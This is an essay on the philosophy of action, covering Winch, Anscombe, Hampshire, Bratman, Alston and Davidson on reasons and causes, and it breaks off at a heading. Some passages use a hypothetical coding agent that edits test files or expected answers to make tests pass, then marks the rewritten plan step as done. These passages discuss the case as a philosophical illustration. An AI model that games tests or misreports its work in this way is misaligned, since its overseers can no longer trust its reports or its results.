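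A defender of Winch could reply that even someone out for a walk has some idea of what a walk is, and could be wrong to call what she is doing a walk, for example if she is running away from a bull. This shows that the concept of a walk has rules, though not that she follows rules in how she walks. The reply supports a weaker claim, that people act under descriptions they understand and that understanding a description involves rules. That claim is enough for Winch's conclusion about the participants' concepts. In the 1990 preface to the second edition of his book, Winch accepted that he had been wrong to call all meaningful behaviour rule-governed, and that his later qualifications had not corrected the mistake.

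MacIntyre's other objection is harder to answer. An agent can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. N may sincerely believe that Labour will preserve industrial peace, and yet vote Labour only because a hypnotist told him to. His belief and the rules of voting would be the same whether he voted because of that belief or because of the hypnotist, so we can't use them to decide between the two explanations. MacIntyre concluded that we need to know whether having the reason made a difference to what N did, and that this is a causal question. Dray faced the same difficulty, since Louis XIV could have had good reasons to withdraw his troops but withdrawn them in a fit of temper.

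One could reply that N can normally tell us why he voted as he did. The philosopher Severin Schroeder defends this first-person authority about reasons as the key idea in Wittgenstein's opposition to causalism. He also argues that reasons and causes belong to different categories, and that we confuse them because "a thought" can mean either the event of thinking something or what someone thinks. "Labour will preserve industrial peace" is not an event, so it could not cause N's hand to move. But N's believing it might still be a cause. People under hypnosis can also be sincerely wrong about why they acted, and Winch's own example of the unposted letter allows for reasons that the agent would deny. So we cannot always settle the matter by asking the agent.

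Winch moved some way towards MacIntyre here too. In the 1990 preface he said he had used the word "cause" carelessly, since we often ask what made someone do something when we want to know his motive. He had meant to reject the idea that such explanations rest on generalisations like those of natural science. On Winch's view, N's belief could make a difference to his vote without any law connecting the two, though Winch does not explain how.

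### Applying the test to machines

Winch's argument is about people, with a few remarks on animals. Applying it to machines goes beyond what he wrote, but his test is useful for asking whose standard makes a machine's output a mistake.

A payroll program that deducts tax twice because of a coding error is doing exactly what its code specifies. It always will unless the hardware fails, so the code cannot be the standard by which the deduction is wrong. That standard is tax law, or what the programmer meant to write. The program conforms to its code much as a planet conforms to Kepler's laws, and the programmer is the one who failed to follow a rule.

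A chess engine conforms to the rules of chess as well as to its code. If it moved a rook diagonally, we could say the move was illegal without looking at the code. There is a right and a wrong way of doing what the engine does, so by Winch's test, read literally, it is applying a rule. But players maintain that rule by objecting to one another's illegal moves. If a programmer had entered the rook's move wrongly, the engine would move rooks diagonally in every game, and nothing in its own operation would mark this as an error. It passes the test only as the man at the ballot box does when he doesn't understand what he is doing. Winch's point about the dog's trick also seems to apply to the engine, since its moves are chess only because of their relation to human players.

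A language model running as an agent differs from the engine because its instruction is part of the text it works from. Suppose a programmer tells the coding agent to make the tests pass and not to change the test files. The agent changes an expected answer in a test file, and the programmer can call this a mistake by the standard of her instruction. Suppose the agent then writes that the change breaks the instruction, and before finishing it restores the file and repairs the program instead.

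The agent can pass the test as Winch states it without this self-correction, because the edit was already a mistake. Self-correction matters more to his further requirement, the possibility of reflection. The programmer could check whether the agent meets that requirement by giving it new cases, as in the example of counting on from 50. If she forbids changes to the documentation instead, the agent should leave the documentation alone and no longer treat the test files as protected. If a separate script generates the expected answers, the agent should treat changing the script to alter them as the same offence as editing the test files. An agent that corrects itself only in familiar cases would be like the person who writes 0, 1, 2 again.

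Training makes it probable that an agent will output "this breaks the instruction", but that does not show that the agent followed no rule or that it is only a better-trained dog. People also learn to correct themselves through training, and Wittgenstein thought that our justifications for following a rule as we do come to an end, after which we simply act. Developers first train language models to predict text, and Winch, using Chinese as his example, denied that understanding a language consists in knowing how probable its words are. But this leaves open what a system may come to be able to do by learning to predict them.

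It is less clear whether the agent has committed itself to anything. Fairhurst amends Winch's test so that an agent follows a rule only if it recognises the commitments involved and an observer could attribute the same ones to it. The coding agent can write that it is bound to leave the test files alone. A colleague who said this on Monday would owe an explanation if she edited the files on Tuesday. But if the agent's Tuesday run has no record of Monday's, it is hard to see what would make Monday's promise its own. A saved record would help, but one could still doubt whether the agent understood the significance of what it wrote, which Winch requires of a voter.

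MacIntyre's second objection also applies. The agent may restore the file because the instruction forbids the change, or because its training rewarded it for avoiding edits that an automatic check would detect. On this occasion, the correction and the sentence explaining it would look the same in either case.

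## Explaining conduct by intentions and plans in Hampshire and Anscombe

Winch's Labour voter, N, can normally say how he is going to vote and why without first studying his own voting record. Two British philosophers writing at about the same time as Winch thought this kind of knowledge was central to explaining action. Stuart Hampshire (1914–2004) argued that people know what they are going to do by deciding to do it. Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001), a pupil of Wittgenstein, argued that we find someone's intention in how the parts of her action serve one another, not in a mental event behind it. Sandis records that Davidson named both in 1963 among the writers who had abandoned the causal view.

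### Deciding and predicting

Hampshire and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published "Decision, Intention, and Certainty" in 1958, and Hampshire developed its ideas in *Thought and Action* (1959). They claimed that people can be certain about their own future actions without relying on evidence. According to an abstract published by Ogleznev, this certainty is necessarily connected with deciding to do something, intending to do it, and doing it intentionally.

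Kenneth McIntyre, in *Intention, Intellect, and Imagination*, illustrates Hampshire's view with Jim, who says that he is going to the shooting range on Saturday. His friend Bill predicts that he won't go, perhaps because he knows that Jim always says this and never goes, or that Jim's car has broken down. If Jim stays at home, Bill's prediction was right, but Jim was not necessarily wrong about what he intended. For Hampshire, an expectation is wrong if it doesn't match what happens, whereas an intention is not wrong just because the person doesn't carry it out.

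Now suppose Jim knows his own record as well as Bill does. He can agree that, going by the record, he will probably stay at home. This may matter if he is wondering whether to pay for a booking, but his missed Saturdays are not in themselves a reason not to go this Saturday. His reasons for going are that he wants to try his new revolver and that the range is open. If he says "I know what I'm like, so I won't be going", either he has given up his intention or he is making an excuse.

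Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question a person answers. Someone who predicts that she will lose a match and someone who decides to throw it both expect to lose. The first has used evidence to answer whether she will lose, a question she could ask about any player. The second has asked whether to lose, which she can ask only about herself, and has answered with whatever she thinks counts in favour of losing.

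Hampshire thinks this prevents us from treating our own intentions as causes we observe in ourselves. Suppose Jim noticed an intention to go to the range, as he might notice a headache coming on, and inferred that he would go. He would then be in Bill's position, though with better evidence. He would still have to decide whether to go, and if he decided against it, the intention he had noticed would be gone. Because his intention depends on his own view of what to do, he can't treat it as a fixed fact and predict from it what he will do. A reviewer of Hampshire's *Freedom of the Individual* in The New York Review of Books (1965) describes a parallel point about regret. When we ask a man why he regrets something, he tells us why it is regrettable, not what caused him to regret it.

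The same reviewer replies that the regret may still have a cause. The man may be unable to defend his attitude and explain it causally at the same moment, but other people can look for the cause while he defends it. This seems right. Hampshire's argument shows that Jim does not learn of his intention in the way he would learn of a cause, but the intention could still be one of the causes of his trip. Hampshire granted that scientists might one day explain all behaviour by laws, and denied only that such explanations could replace the ones we give when we justify what we do.

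Hampshire and Hart also held that if someone claims to know from evidence what he will do, he implies that it is not fully up to him. Hieronymi describes a case that counts against this. A woman is certain that she will adopt a child, because her best friend is certain of it and she trusts her friend's judgement. But she has not yet decided, because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, she doesn't need to forget the prediction, and her confidence in her friend can only grow. Deciding is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, whether or not the person is certain of the outcome. A person with a 30% chance of developing a genetic illness is uncertain whether she will get it, but she cannot sensibly decide whether to. So a person can both predict and decide what she will do, but the prediction cannot take the place of the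 decision.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If we ask the woman on her way to the postbox why she is crossing the road, she says "to post a letter". If we ask why she is holding up the cyclist, she says "I didn't know I was", and the question does not apply. Nor does it apply if someone says that he knocked a cup off the table because he was startled, since this explains why it happened without giving a reason for doing it. The question does apply when the answer is "no particular reason", just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket applies when the answer is "none".

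Anscombe admits that the relevant sense of "Why?" is hard to define without circularity, since we are tempted to say that it is the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She identifies it largely by the answers it allows, which must make some sense as ways of getting something done. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) repeats the example of a man who can't be going upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the basement.

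People can sometimes answer one "Why?" question about what they are doing but not the next. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. He is running to catch it but may have no idea whether he expected to get there in time or hoped the driver would see him and wait. Anscombe can still count the running as intentional, because the runner knows he is doing it to catch the bus.

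The most famous example in her book is a man working a pump that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the water, and the man knows this. The people in the house are political leaders whom he wants out of the way. We can describe what he is doing in several ways:

1. He is moving his arm up and down.
2. He is pumping.
3. He is replenishing the water supply of the house.
4. He is poisoning the people in the house.

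If we ask why he is doing what one line describes, the next line gives the answer. The four lines describe one action, and each takes in more of its circumstances than the one before. The man is also casting a shadow on the rocks behind him, but he would not accept the question "Why?" about that. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that the man reasons in the opposite direction, from wanting to get rid of the people in the house back to something he can do at once, which is to move his arm.

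The series also has an end. The man hopes that better people will then take power and bring about a just society, but he has no clear idea how. Millgram thinks this is why bringing about a just society is something the man hopes for and not part of what he is doing.

In another version, the man has no interest in politics and pumps only because it is his job, though he knows the water is poisoned. Anscombe thinks he cannot settle what his intention is by telling himself "I am only earning my pay". We would believe him only if he was doing just what he would have done anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds that even if we believe him, he seems to poison the people in the house intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to.

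### Knowledge without observation

Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply if the agent has to find out what she is doing by watching herself. We can usually tell without looking whether our legs are crossed, and Anscombe thinks we know our intentional actions without observation too. This is harder to accept when the action takes place partly outside the body. *Elizabeth Anscombe and the Classical Will* discusses her example of opening a window. I can see the window going up, as anyone else can, but I also know without observation that I am opening it. It is puzzling that I could know the same event in both ways.

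Anscombe's solution depends on a difference between two kinds of mistake. A man goes round a shop with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the two lists match word for word and both say butter, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective has made a mistake in his record and corrects it by changing his list, while the shopper has made a mistake in what he did and corrects it by changing what is in the basket, since it would be absurd for him to cross out "butter" and write "margarine".

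My knowledge that I am opening the window is like the shopper's list. If the window is stuck, I have to look to find that out, but the mistake is in what I have done. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge and says that it is "the cause of what it understands". She means, roughly, that the movements would not count as opening a window unless the agent understood them that way. She does not mean that the knowledge comes first and sets off the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she denies that an intention and the act that carries it out are related as cause and effect.

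This is also why Anscombe rejects the idea that an intention is something extra added to a movement. Millgram reconstructs one of her arguments using a cook who intentionally makes a salad but unintentionally gets soap into it, because he is chopping the vegetables on a soapy board. If his intention were a separate item, it seems that it could pick out any description of what he is doing, and he might be chopping vegetables as part of his journey to work. Millgram doubts that this will persuade anyone who thinks of an intention as a mental state that directs the movement, because no state could direct the chopping of vegetables as a way of getting to work. This objection seems fair. There are also intentions that no present action expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to have either a drink with dinner or dessert, but not both. It is hard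 to say what this person is already doing that contains the intention.

### What a plan adds to a belief and a desire

The American philosopher Michael Bratman starts from intentions like these. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that they are mental states in their own right and work as parts of plans. In one of his examples, a man can stop at either of two bookshops after work, but not both, and his desires and beliefs favour neither. Once he decides on one, he intends to go there, although he wants to no more than before.

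He is now committed to going to the bookshop. His desire to go was one influence among others on what he might do, whereas his intention settles the matter unless he reopens it. A plan usually starts out incomplete, so he still has to work out the means, such as which bus to take and when to leave. The plan also rules out some options, so he can't sensibly agree to meet a friend across town at the same time. He will also resist reconsidering, because if he compared the two shops again at every corner, he would waste his evening and nobody could rely on what he had told them. He should think again if he hears that the bookshop has closed, but not every time it occurs to him that he could.

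A belief and a desire could explain why the man went to a bookshop. His plan also explains why he went to this one, why he left work early, and why he turned down the friend. Because some of these actions come hours before he reaches the shop, a momentary wish for a book would not connect them as the plan does.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who intends to do something must also believe that she will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that intending to do something just is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. *Why Cognitivism?* examines the standard arguments for views of this kind, including the argument that we could not otherwise plan around our intentions, and finds none of them compelling. Bratman gives a good counterexample, in which a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to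 ride straight past. He has decided to stop but is not at all sure that he will. If Bratman is right, the certainty Hampshire describes accompanies intention only when we have no reason to doubt that we will do what we have decided.

### Alston's action plans

Bratman's account of what plans do is compatible with the view that they explain actions by causing them. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, asks what we mean when we say that someone opened the refrigerator in order to get some beer. He thinks we are describing what the person is up to at the time of the action. On the usual causal reading, we mean that a desire for beer and a belief about where to find it came before the action and helped cause it.

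An action plan, in his sense, is a representation of a goal and the means to it, which the agent uses to guide his action as he performs it. A man reaching for the refrigerator door compares what is happening with what should be happening. If the handle sticks, he notices and tries something else. If the door swings open by itself, he stops pulling and reaches for the beer, because pulling was in the plan only to get the door open. He may also believe that opening the door will displace some air, but this is not in his plan, since nothing he does depends on whether it happens. To say that he opened the door in order to get beer is to say that opening the door was in the plan because he believed it would let him get beer.

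Alston's best argument uses the example of a man who changes his mind partway through an action. The man goes to the refrigerator for tonic to put in his gin. As he begins to open the door, he decides that a cold beer would be better, and he continues the same movement. From then on he is opening the door to get beer, although he went there because he wanted tonic. John McDowell makes a related point about ordinary plans in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action* (2011). He argues that when someone waiting to cross a street sees the light turn green and sets off, her intention for the future becomes the intention in her action, and that this intention changes as she completes each part of the crossing.

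The argument works against the view that an action's purpose lies in what started it, but not against every causal view, because a causalist can say that the wish for beer takes over as the cause of the rest of the movement. Alston largely concedes this. He rejects readings such as Dray's because they do not explain why the agent did this and not something else. He also grants that his own reading presupposes that using the plan contributes causally to the action, although he thinks we do not assert this when we state someone's purpose. Alston can therefore answer MacIntyre's question to Winch by saying that, of all the reasons a man has for opening the door, his operative reason is the goal that governs how he goes about it.

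Alston compares an action plan to a computer program. When we say that a word processor is making a space in order to insert a paragraph, we are describing the structure of the running program, and we need not know anything about the electronics.

### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

By then computer scientists had begun to build programs around plans. A robot that recalculated its best action at every moment would never get anything done, and Bratman's account suggested a remedy. In 1988 he published a design for such a program with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had built a similar system and applied it to faults in the Space Shuttle's thrusters, and Georgeff and Anand Rao later gave the approach a formal logic. Programs of this type have a belief-desire-intention architecture. Their "beliefs" are stored data about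 their surroundings, their "desires" are goals, and their "intentions" are plans they have adopted but not yet finished. Most also have a library of ready-made plans, each labelled with its goal and the conditions under which it applies.

Imagine a robot that is delivering a parcel to room 12 on the second floor. It has adopted a plan to take the lift, go to the room and hand the parcel over. One cycle of its program might run as follows:

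1. The robot's sensors detect that the lift is out of order, and the program updates its beliefs.
2. The next step of the plan is now impossible, so the program searches its library for other ways of reaching the second floor. It finds one plan for using a ramp and another for waiting until someone repairs the lift.
3. It checks which of these plans apply and fit its other intentions. It chooses the ramp and adds that plan beneath the intention to deliver the parcel.
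4. It carries out one step, turning left towards the ramp, and starts the cycle again.

The program keeps the intention to deliver the parcel until it has done so, finds that it cannot, or learns that the sender has cancelled. Programmers must also choose how often it should reconsider. In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff tested the effects of this choice in a simulated world. Agents that stuck to their plans did better than agents that reconsidered often when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed fast. This supports Bratman's claim that resisting reconsideration can be sensible even though it sometimes means missing an opportunity.

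The robot's intention has much of the structure Bratman describes. It settles what to do, leaves means to fill in and rules out conflicting plans. It is also like the shopper's list, because if the robot finds that it has taken the parcel to room 14, it moves the parcel and does not change the plan. A programmer could even have the robot answer Anscombe's question by reading upwards through its intentions. It would answer that it is turning left to reach the ramp, going to the ramp to reach the second floor, and going to the second floor to deliver the parcel.

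If we then ask what is good about delivering the parcel, the robot can answer only that someone entered the goal. Anscombe thinks a person's answers must end with something the person sees as desirable in some way. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud but cannot say what is good about having one, we do not understand him, and the robot is always in his position.

Making the robot less predictable would not help. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a computer that, when in a certain state, has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it. The designer no longer directly determines what it does, but it is not clear that the computer itself is in control. O'Brien notes that critics make a similar complaint about causal theories of human action, on which desires and beliefs seem to produce the movement while the agent does nothing. So if the robot falls short here,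 the reason can't simply be that its behavior is caused.

### A language model's written plan

A language model agent often writes its own plan. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing program. The agent writes that it will run the tests, find the fault, repair the function and run the tests again, and then does so in that order. On Alston's account, the plan explains the agent's conduct if the agent is using it as a guide. The programmer could check this by changing a step in the written plan halfway through, or by moving the function to another file, and seeing whether the agent adjusts what it does to reach the same goal. If the agent behaves the same way whatever is in the plan, the plan is not guiding it. Whether a model also plans internally, and how far to trust the reasoning it writes down, are further empirical questions.

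Anscombe's shopping list suggests a different check. Suppose the third step of the agent's plan is to repair the function, but the agent changes the expected answers in the test file instead. If it then compares this with its plan, restores the file and repairs the function, it is using the plan as the shopper uses his list. But if it rewrites the step as "update the expected answers" and marks it as done, its plan works like the detective's list. An agent can also change its plan because it has a reason to act differently, rather than because it has already done so. A shopper who finds that the butter has sold out may write "margarine" before he buys any, and the agent may likewise discover that the tests are wrong and revise its plan before it changes them.

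It is harder to say whether the agent has practical knowledge. Rereading its written plan at each step does not rule this out, since the shopper reads his list too. But when the programmer asks why the agent opened a certain file, it can work out the answer from the record of what it has done so far, and a different model could give the same answer from the same record. The answer "to find the fault" may then be correct, but the agent could know it in the way that the detective knows what the shopper is doing.

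The agent seems better placed when it writes what it will do next, because there is nothing yet to observe. But then we have to ask Hampshire's question, whether it has decided or only predicted. The programmer could test this by comparing its responses to two messages. The first, that the specification changed last week and the tests are out of date, gives it a reason to edit them. The second, that most agents edit the tests at this point, is evidence about what it will do but no reason to do it. If the agent is deciding, only the first message should change its plan. This is a particular worry with a language model because it is trained to predict text, so a remark about what agents usually do may make the same behaviour more probable in the text that follows. People are suggestible too, so a slight effect would prove little. But if the agent regularly followed such remarks, its plans would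 look more like forecasts of what a typical agent does.

Even if the agent passed all these tests, Anscombe would treat its written plan as an expression of intention and look for the intention itself in how the agent's steps serve one another. Suppose the agent writes "repair the function", but each of its edits only makes the function return the right answers for the inputs that the software tests use. On her account, the agent is getting the software tests to pass, not repairing the function, whatever it wrote in its plan.

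## Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Dray and Winch explain an action by showing how it made sense to the agent. Hempel and MacIntyre objected that someone can have a reason that makes sense of what she does and yet act for a different one. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher, made this objection the centre of his case for causalism in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many of his contemporaries thought a short argument had already shown that reasons could not be causes.

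### The logical connection argument

The best-known version of this argument is in A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961). Melden considers a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. A causalist would say that the driver's intention to signal caused him to do it. Melden thought that Hume's account of causation ruled this out. His argument has four steps:

1. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect. We can say what a spark is, for example, without mentioning the fire it starts.
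2. We identify an intention by the action it is an intention to do. We can't say what the driver's intention is without mentioning signalling.
3. So the intention is not logically distinct from the signalling.
4. So the intention can't be the cause of the signalling.

Melden wrote about acts of will, but Sandis reports that the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright pointed out that the argument ought to work equally well for decisions, desires and reasons. If it does, the driver's intention must explain his action in some other way. Melden thought it gives us a fuller description of the action. We saw a man raising his arm, and now we know he was signalling.

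Not all the anti-causalists of the 1950s relied on this argument, at least in Melden's form. Sandis finds versions of it in several of them, but also large differences. R. S. Peters, for instance, denied that a person's own reasons are causes, but allowed that motives and other factors can causally explain behaviour. Melden also defended his view with an account of agency on which a reason bears on an action through the person who chooses to act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Anscombe held all the views Davidson was attacking. So the failure of the logical connection argument would not refute everyone Davidson listed as an opponent.

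### The primary reason

Davidson begins with what a reason has to do. If it explains why someone acted, it must let us see what he saw in the action. This takes two attitudes, which together make up what Davidson calls the primary reason:

- a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and
- a belief that this action is of that kind.

The driver wants to let other people know that he is turning, and he believes that raising his arm will do this. "Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term that covers desires, moral views, aesthetic principles and passing fancies. An agent can have a pro attitude toward an action without thinking it worthwhile. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and finally gives in, though he never believes it worth doing.

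Like Anscombe, Davidson holds that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In his example, he flips a switch to turn on the light and so alerts a prowler he does not know about. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Davidson therefore requires that the primary reason for an action under a description consist of the agent's pro attitude towards actions with some property and the agent's belief that the action, under that description, has that property.

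This condition captures much of what the anti-causalists wanted. We can always use the contents of the two attitudes to construct a short argument that the action had some merit from the agent's point of view. We can't do this when frost bursts a pipe. Davidson agrees that this element of justification distinguishes explanation by reasons from other explanations, but he denies that it is enough. His second thesis is that the primary reason for an action is also its cause.

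### Two reasons for one act

Davidson mentions a man who is poisoning Charles and has two motives. We can fill in the case so that each motive would be sufficient on its own:

- He wants to save Charles pain, and believes that the poison will do so.
- He wants Charles out of the way, and believes that the poison will do that too.

Suppose that he acts only to get Charles out of the way. Fit alone can't make this true, because both pairs of attitudes fit the act equally well. Dray could construct a calculation from either pair to show that poisoning Charles was the thing to do. We could redescribe the act as a mercy killing or as the removal of a rival, but we don't know which redescription is correct until we know which reason he acted on. Asking him may not help, just as it wouldn't help to ask MacIntyre's hypnotised voter. Davidson thinks people are particularly likely to be mistaken about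 which reason they acted on when they have two and like only one of them.

On Davidson's account, the man acted from one motive rather than the other because only that one caused him to poison Charles. Perhaps he thought about how much easier his life would be, went to the cupboard and took out the poison, while his pity for Charles played no part. Asking what he would have done without one of the motives doesn't show which one he acted on if each was sufficient, because he would have poisoned Charles whichever one he had lacked. The causal account also allows for a man who acts from both motives, because an event can have more than one cause.

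Davidson makes the same point about Melden's driver. Melden had said that if a man is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and raises his arm, then in that setting he signals. Davidson replies that this may be so, but it does not explain why the man raised his arm. He had a reason to raise it, but he might have raised it to wave to a friend. If he raised it in order to signal, we still need to understand how his reason relates to his action.

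Philosophers now call this Davidson's Challenge. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to say what else distinguishes the reason someone acted on from the reasons she merely had. Hempel had made much the same point against Dray, but he concluded that the explanation needed a law, and Davidson that it needed a cause. Neither conclusion strictly follows. Davidson says only that, without a satisfactory alternative, the causal account is the one that promises to explain the connection. Later anti-causalists have therefore looked for alternatives. The same question arises for the coding agent that changed its tests.

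### Events and their descriptions

Davidson's reply to the logical connection argument depends on distinguishing an event from the ways we describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it, so the description "sunburn" already mentions the cause. But the exposure and the burn are separate events, and the exposure causes the burn. In Davidson's more extreme case, A caused B and we call A "the cause of B". It is then a truth of logic that the cause of B caused B, but it doesn't follow that A did not cause B.

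Melden's first step is therefore ambiguous. It is plausible if it means that a cause and its effect must be two separate events, but false if it means that no description of one may mention the other. His second step is about how we describe intentions, so it supports the conclusion only on the false reading of the first.

What the driver intends is also distinct from what he does. Davidson notes that "I wanted to turn on the light" does not entail "I turned on the light". Countless acts would have satisfied the want, but the actual one happened at a precise moment and in a particular way. Similarly, the driver intends to perform a kind of action, signalling. His intention does not specify the alleged effect, which is the particular movement of his arm at ten past four, and he would have had the same intention if his arm had been stuck.

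Melden's version of the argument seems to fail. Annette Baier complained in a 1962 review that Melden never made clear what he meant by a Humean cause. Von Wright thought the argument's defenders were substantially right but was not sure anyone had yet presented it convincingly. Sandis, who is sympathetic to the anti-causalists, accepts that it is at best difficult to show that a logical connection excludes a causal one.

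Davidson also answers several other objections to causalism, including the objection that beliefs and desires are states and only events can be causes. He replies that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is a state. He adds that there is usually an event as well, such as the driver noticing his turn coming up.

Another objection is that we normally know our reasons without evidence, which is the kind of knowledge that interested Hampshire and Anscombe, whereas we seem to need evidence to know what caused something. Davidson accepts that we rarely need evidence about our own reasons, but he does not see why this would show that they are not causes. People can know that a rock broke a window because they saw it happen, without having observed a series of similar cases. This reply does not explain how the poisoner knows which of his motives moved him, when he does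 know, but the anti-causalist has to explain that too.

Melden also feared that if actions had causes, the agent would be the helpless victim of what went on inside him. Davidson thinks this assumes that where there is a cause, someone or something must be forcing the agent to act. If the driver's own wish to signal and his noticing the turn caused him to signal, nobody forced him to do it.

### Laws and anomalous monism

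The most serious objection concerns laws. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that ordinary causal statements imply generalisations, but statements about people's reasons do not. If a man handed over his wallet because someone threatened him, it does not follow that he would do it again in the same circumstances.

Davidson rejects the reply that there are rough laws about how people respond to threats, which psychologists may make more precise. The reason we later give for an action was usually only one of many considerations the agent had at the time. To predict what he would do, we would need to know how much weight he gave each of them, and we cannot learn that from a generalisation about a single desire, however much we refine it.

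Davidson nevertheless agrees with Hume that causes require laws. He argues that the law need not use the words in which we describe the cause and the effect. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, and there is probably no strict law about hurricanes and catastrophes either. If there is a law, it is about things like pressure, temperature and the movement of air. Similarly, a law may cover a reason and an action without mentioning reasons or actions.

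In "Mental Events" (1970) Davidson worked out what this implies about the mind. He starts from three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical events as causes. The driver's noticing the turn, for instance, causes his arm to rise.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law that has no exceptions.
3. There are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain events described in mental terms.

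These look inconsistent, because the first two seem to require a strict law connecting noticing with the rising of arms, and the third says that there isn't one. But an event falls under a law only as described in a certain way. The principles can therefore all be true if the driver's noticing the turn has another description. Davidson then argues as follows:

1. The noticing caused the arm to rise, so some strict law covers the two events.
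2. That law does not use mental terms.
3. Only physics holds out the prospect of a complete system of strict laws, so the law is a physical one.
4. The noticing therefore has a physical description, which means that it is a physical event.

Davidson calls this view anomalous monism. It is monist because it identifies mental events with physical ones, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws govern mental events as such. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, earlier philosophers who identified the mind with the brain expected scientists to justify this by discovering laws correlating kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Davidson's argument for the identity relies partly on the claim that there are no such laws. He identifies this driver's noticing on this occasion with some physical event, but allows that another driver's noticing may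 be a different kind of physical event.

Davidson supports the third principle by arguing that we can't ascribe beliefs and desires one at a time. Suppose we try to define the belief that there is life on Mars as a tendency to say "yes" when asked, "Is there life on Mars?" The definition works only if the person understands English, means what he says and is answering the question. These conditions are themselves mental, and every attempt to replace them brings in more mental conditions. The beliefs and desires we ascribe to him also have to make reasonable sense as a whole, so we may have to revise what we thought he believed when we learn more about what he wants. No such standard of rationality governs how we apply physical concepts. Davidson concludes that no strict law could connect a physical description to a mental one, though he admits that he has not proved it.

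The second principle, which resembles Hempel's reply to Scriven, is more doubtful, and in 1970 Davidson assumed it without argument. We could accept that a motive caused the poisoning but deny that every cause falls under a law with no exceptions. We would then have Davidson's answer to his own challenge without anomalous monism.

Davidson's later remarks also weaken the monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he came to think that strict laws would describe the distribution of matter and forces over a region much larger than the agent. Such a description applies to the driver's noticing the turn only as "occurring in the Milky Way" does, so we could not use it to identify which physical event the noticing was.

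### Whether the mental does any causal work

If anomalous monism is true, the driver's noticing the turn causes his arm to rise, and a physical law covers the two events. Critics object that only the physical features of the noticing then seem to matter. If an event with the same physical features had occurred in his brain but had not been a noticing, his arm would apparently still have risen.

The encyclopedia article *Mental Causation* distinguishes the claim that mental events have no effects from the claim that no event causes anything in virtue of being mental. Davidson clearly denies the first, because he thinks that mental events are physical events and that physical events have effects. Philosophers including Brian McLaughlin, Jaegwon Kim and Ernest Sosa have argued about whether he is committed to the second. Davidson's own newspaper example shows why that commitment would be worrying.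 The hurricane reported on page 5 caused the catastrophe, but not in virtue of being reported on page 5. If "noticing the turn" resembles "the event on page 5", it identifies the right cause but does not explain why the arm went up.

Davidson answers that causes have their effects however we describe them. He therefore sees no sense in asking whether the noticing caused the movement as a mental event or as a physical one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he explicitly said "mental" marks a category of concepts, not of things. The philosopher John Heil thinks most critics have missed this. In Heil's reading, Davidson has one event and two vocabularies for it, and is not committed to mental and physical properties in any serious sense, so the theory contains no mental properties for critics to call idle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, by contrast,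 classifies anomalous monism as a type of property dualism, the interpretation Heil rejects.

Davidson needs more than the claim that causation does not depend on how we describe events. *Mental Causation* gives the example of one thing weighing less than another, which is true however we describe the two things, but is still true because of how much each weighs. Events could likewise have their effects because of some of their features and not others. Heil goes further than Davidson, because he thinks that whatever makes it true that the driver noticed the turn also makes the physical description true. If so, the mental description does not pick out an extra feature that might make no causal difference.

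We still need to explain why "because he noticed the turn" is a better explanation than "because of the event on page 5". Davidson can say that drivers who notice their turn and want to signal usually do signal. This is not a strict law, but it gives us reason to think that some law applies in the particular case, and there is no similar pattern involving page numbers. He also held that mental characteristics depend on physical ones, so two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. If he is right, the critics can't appeal to an event that is physically just like the noticing but isn't a noticing, provided that everything else the noticing depends on is also the same.

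Daniel Hutto, in the collection that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses, thinks that anomalous monism can survive the objection only on a weak reading, which no longer explains the mysterious connection between reasons and actions. He suggests that we should stop treating explanations by reasons as on a par with the causal explanations of natural science, and thinks we may eventually have to give up causalism.

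The objection is less serious for Davidson's treatment of the poisoner, which requires only that one motive was a cause and the other was not. That could be true even if motives had their effects solely because of their physical features. But we also want to say that what the man wanted mattered, and that he reached for the poison because it was Charles he wanted out of the way. This is harder for Davidson to explain if the critics are right.

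### Deviant causal chains

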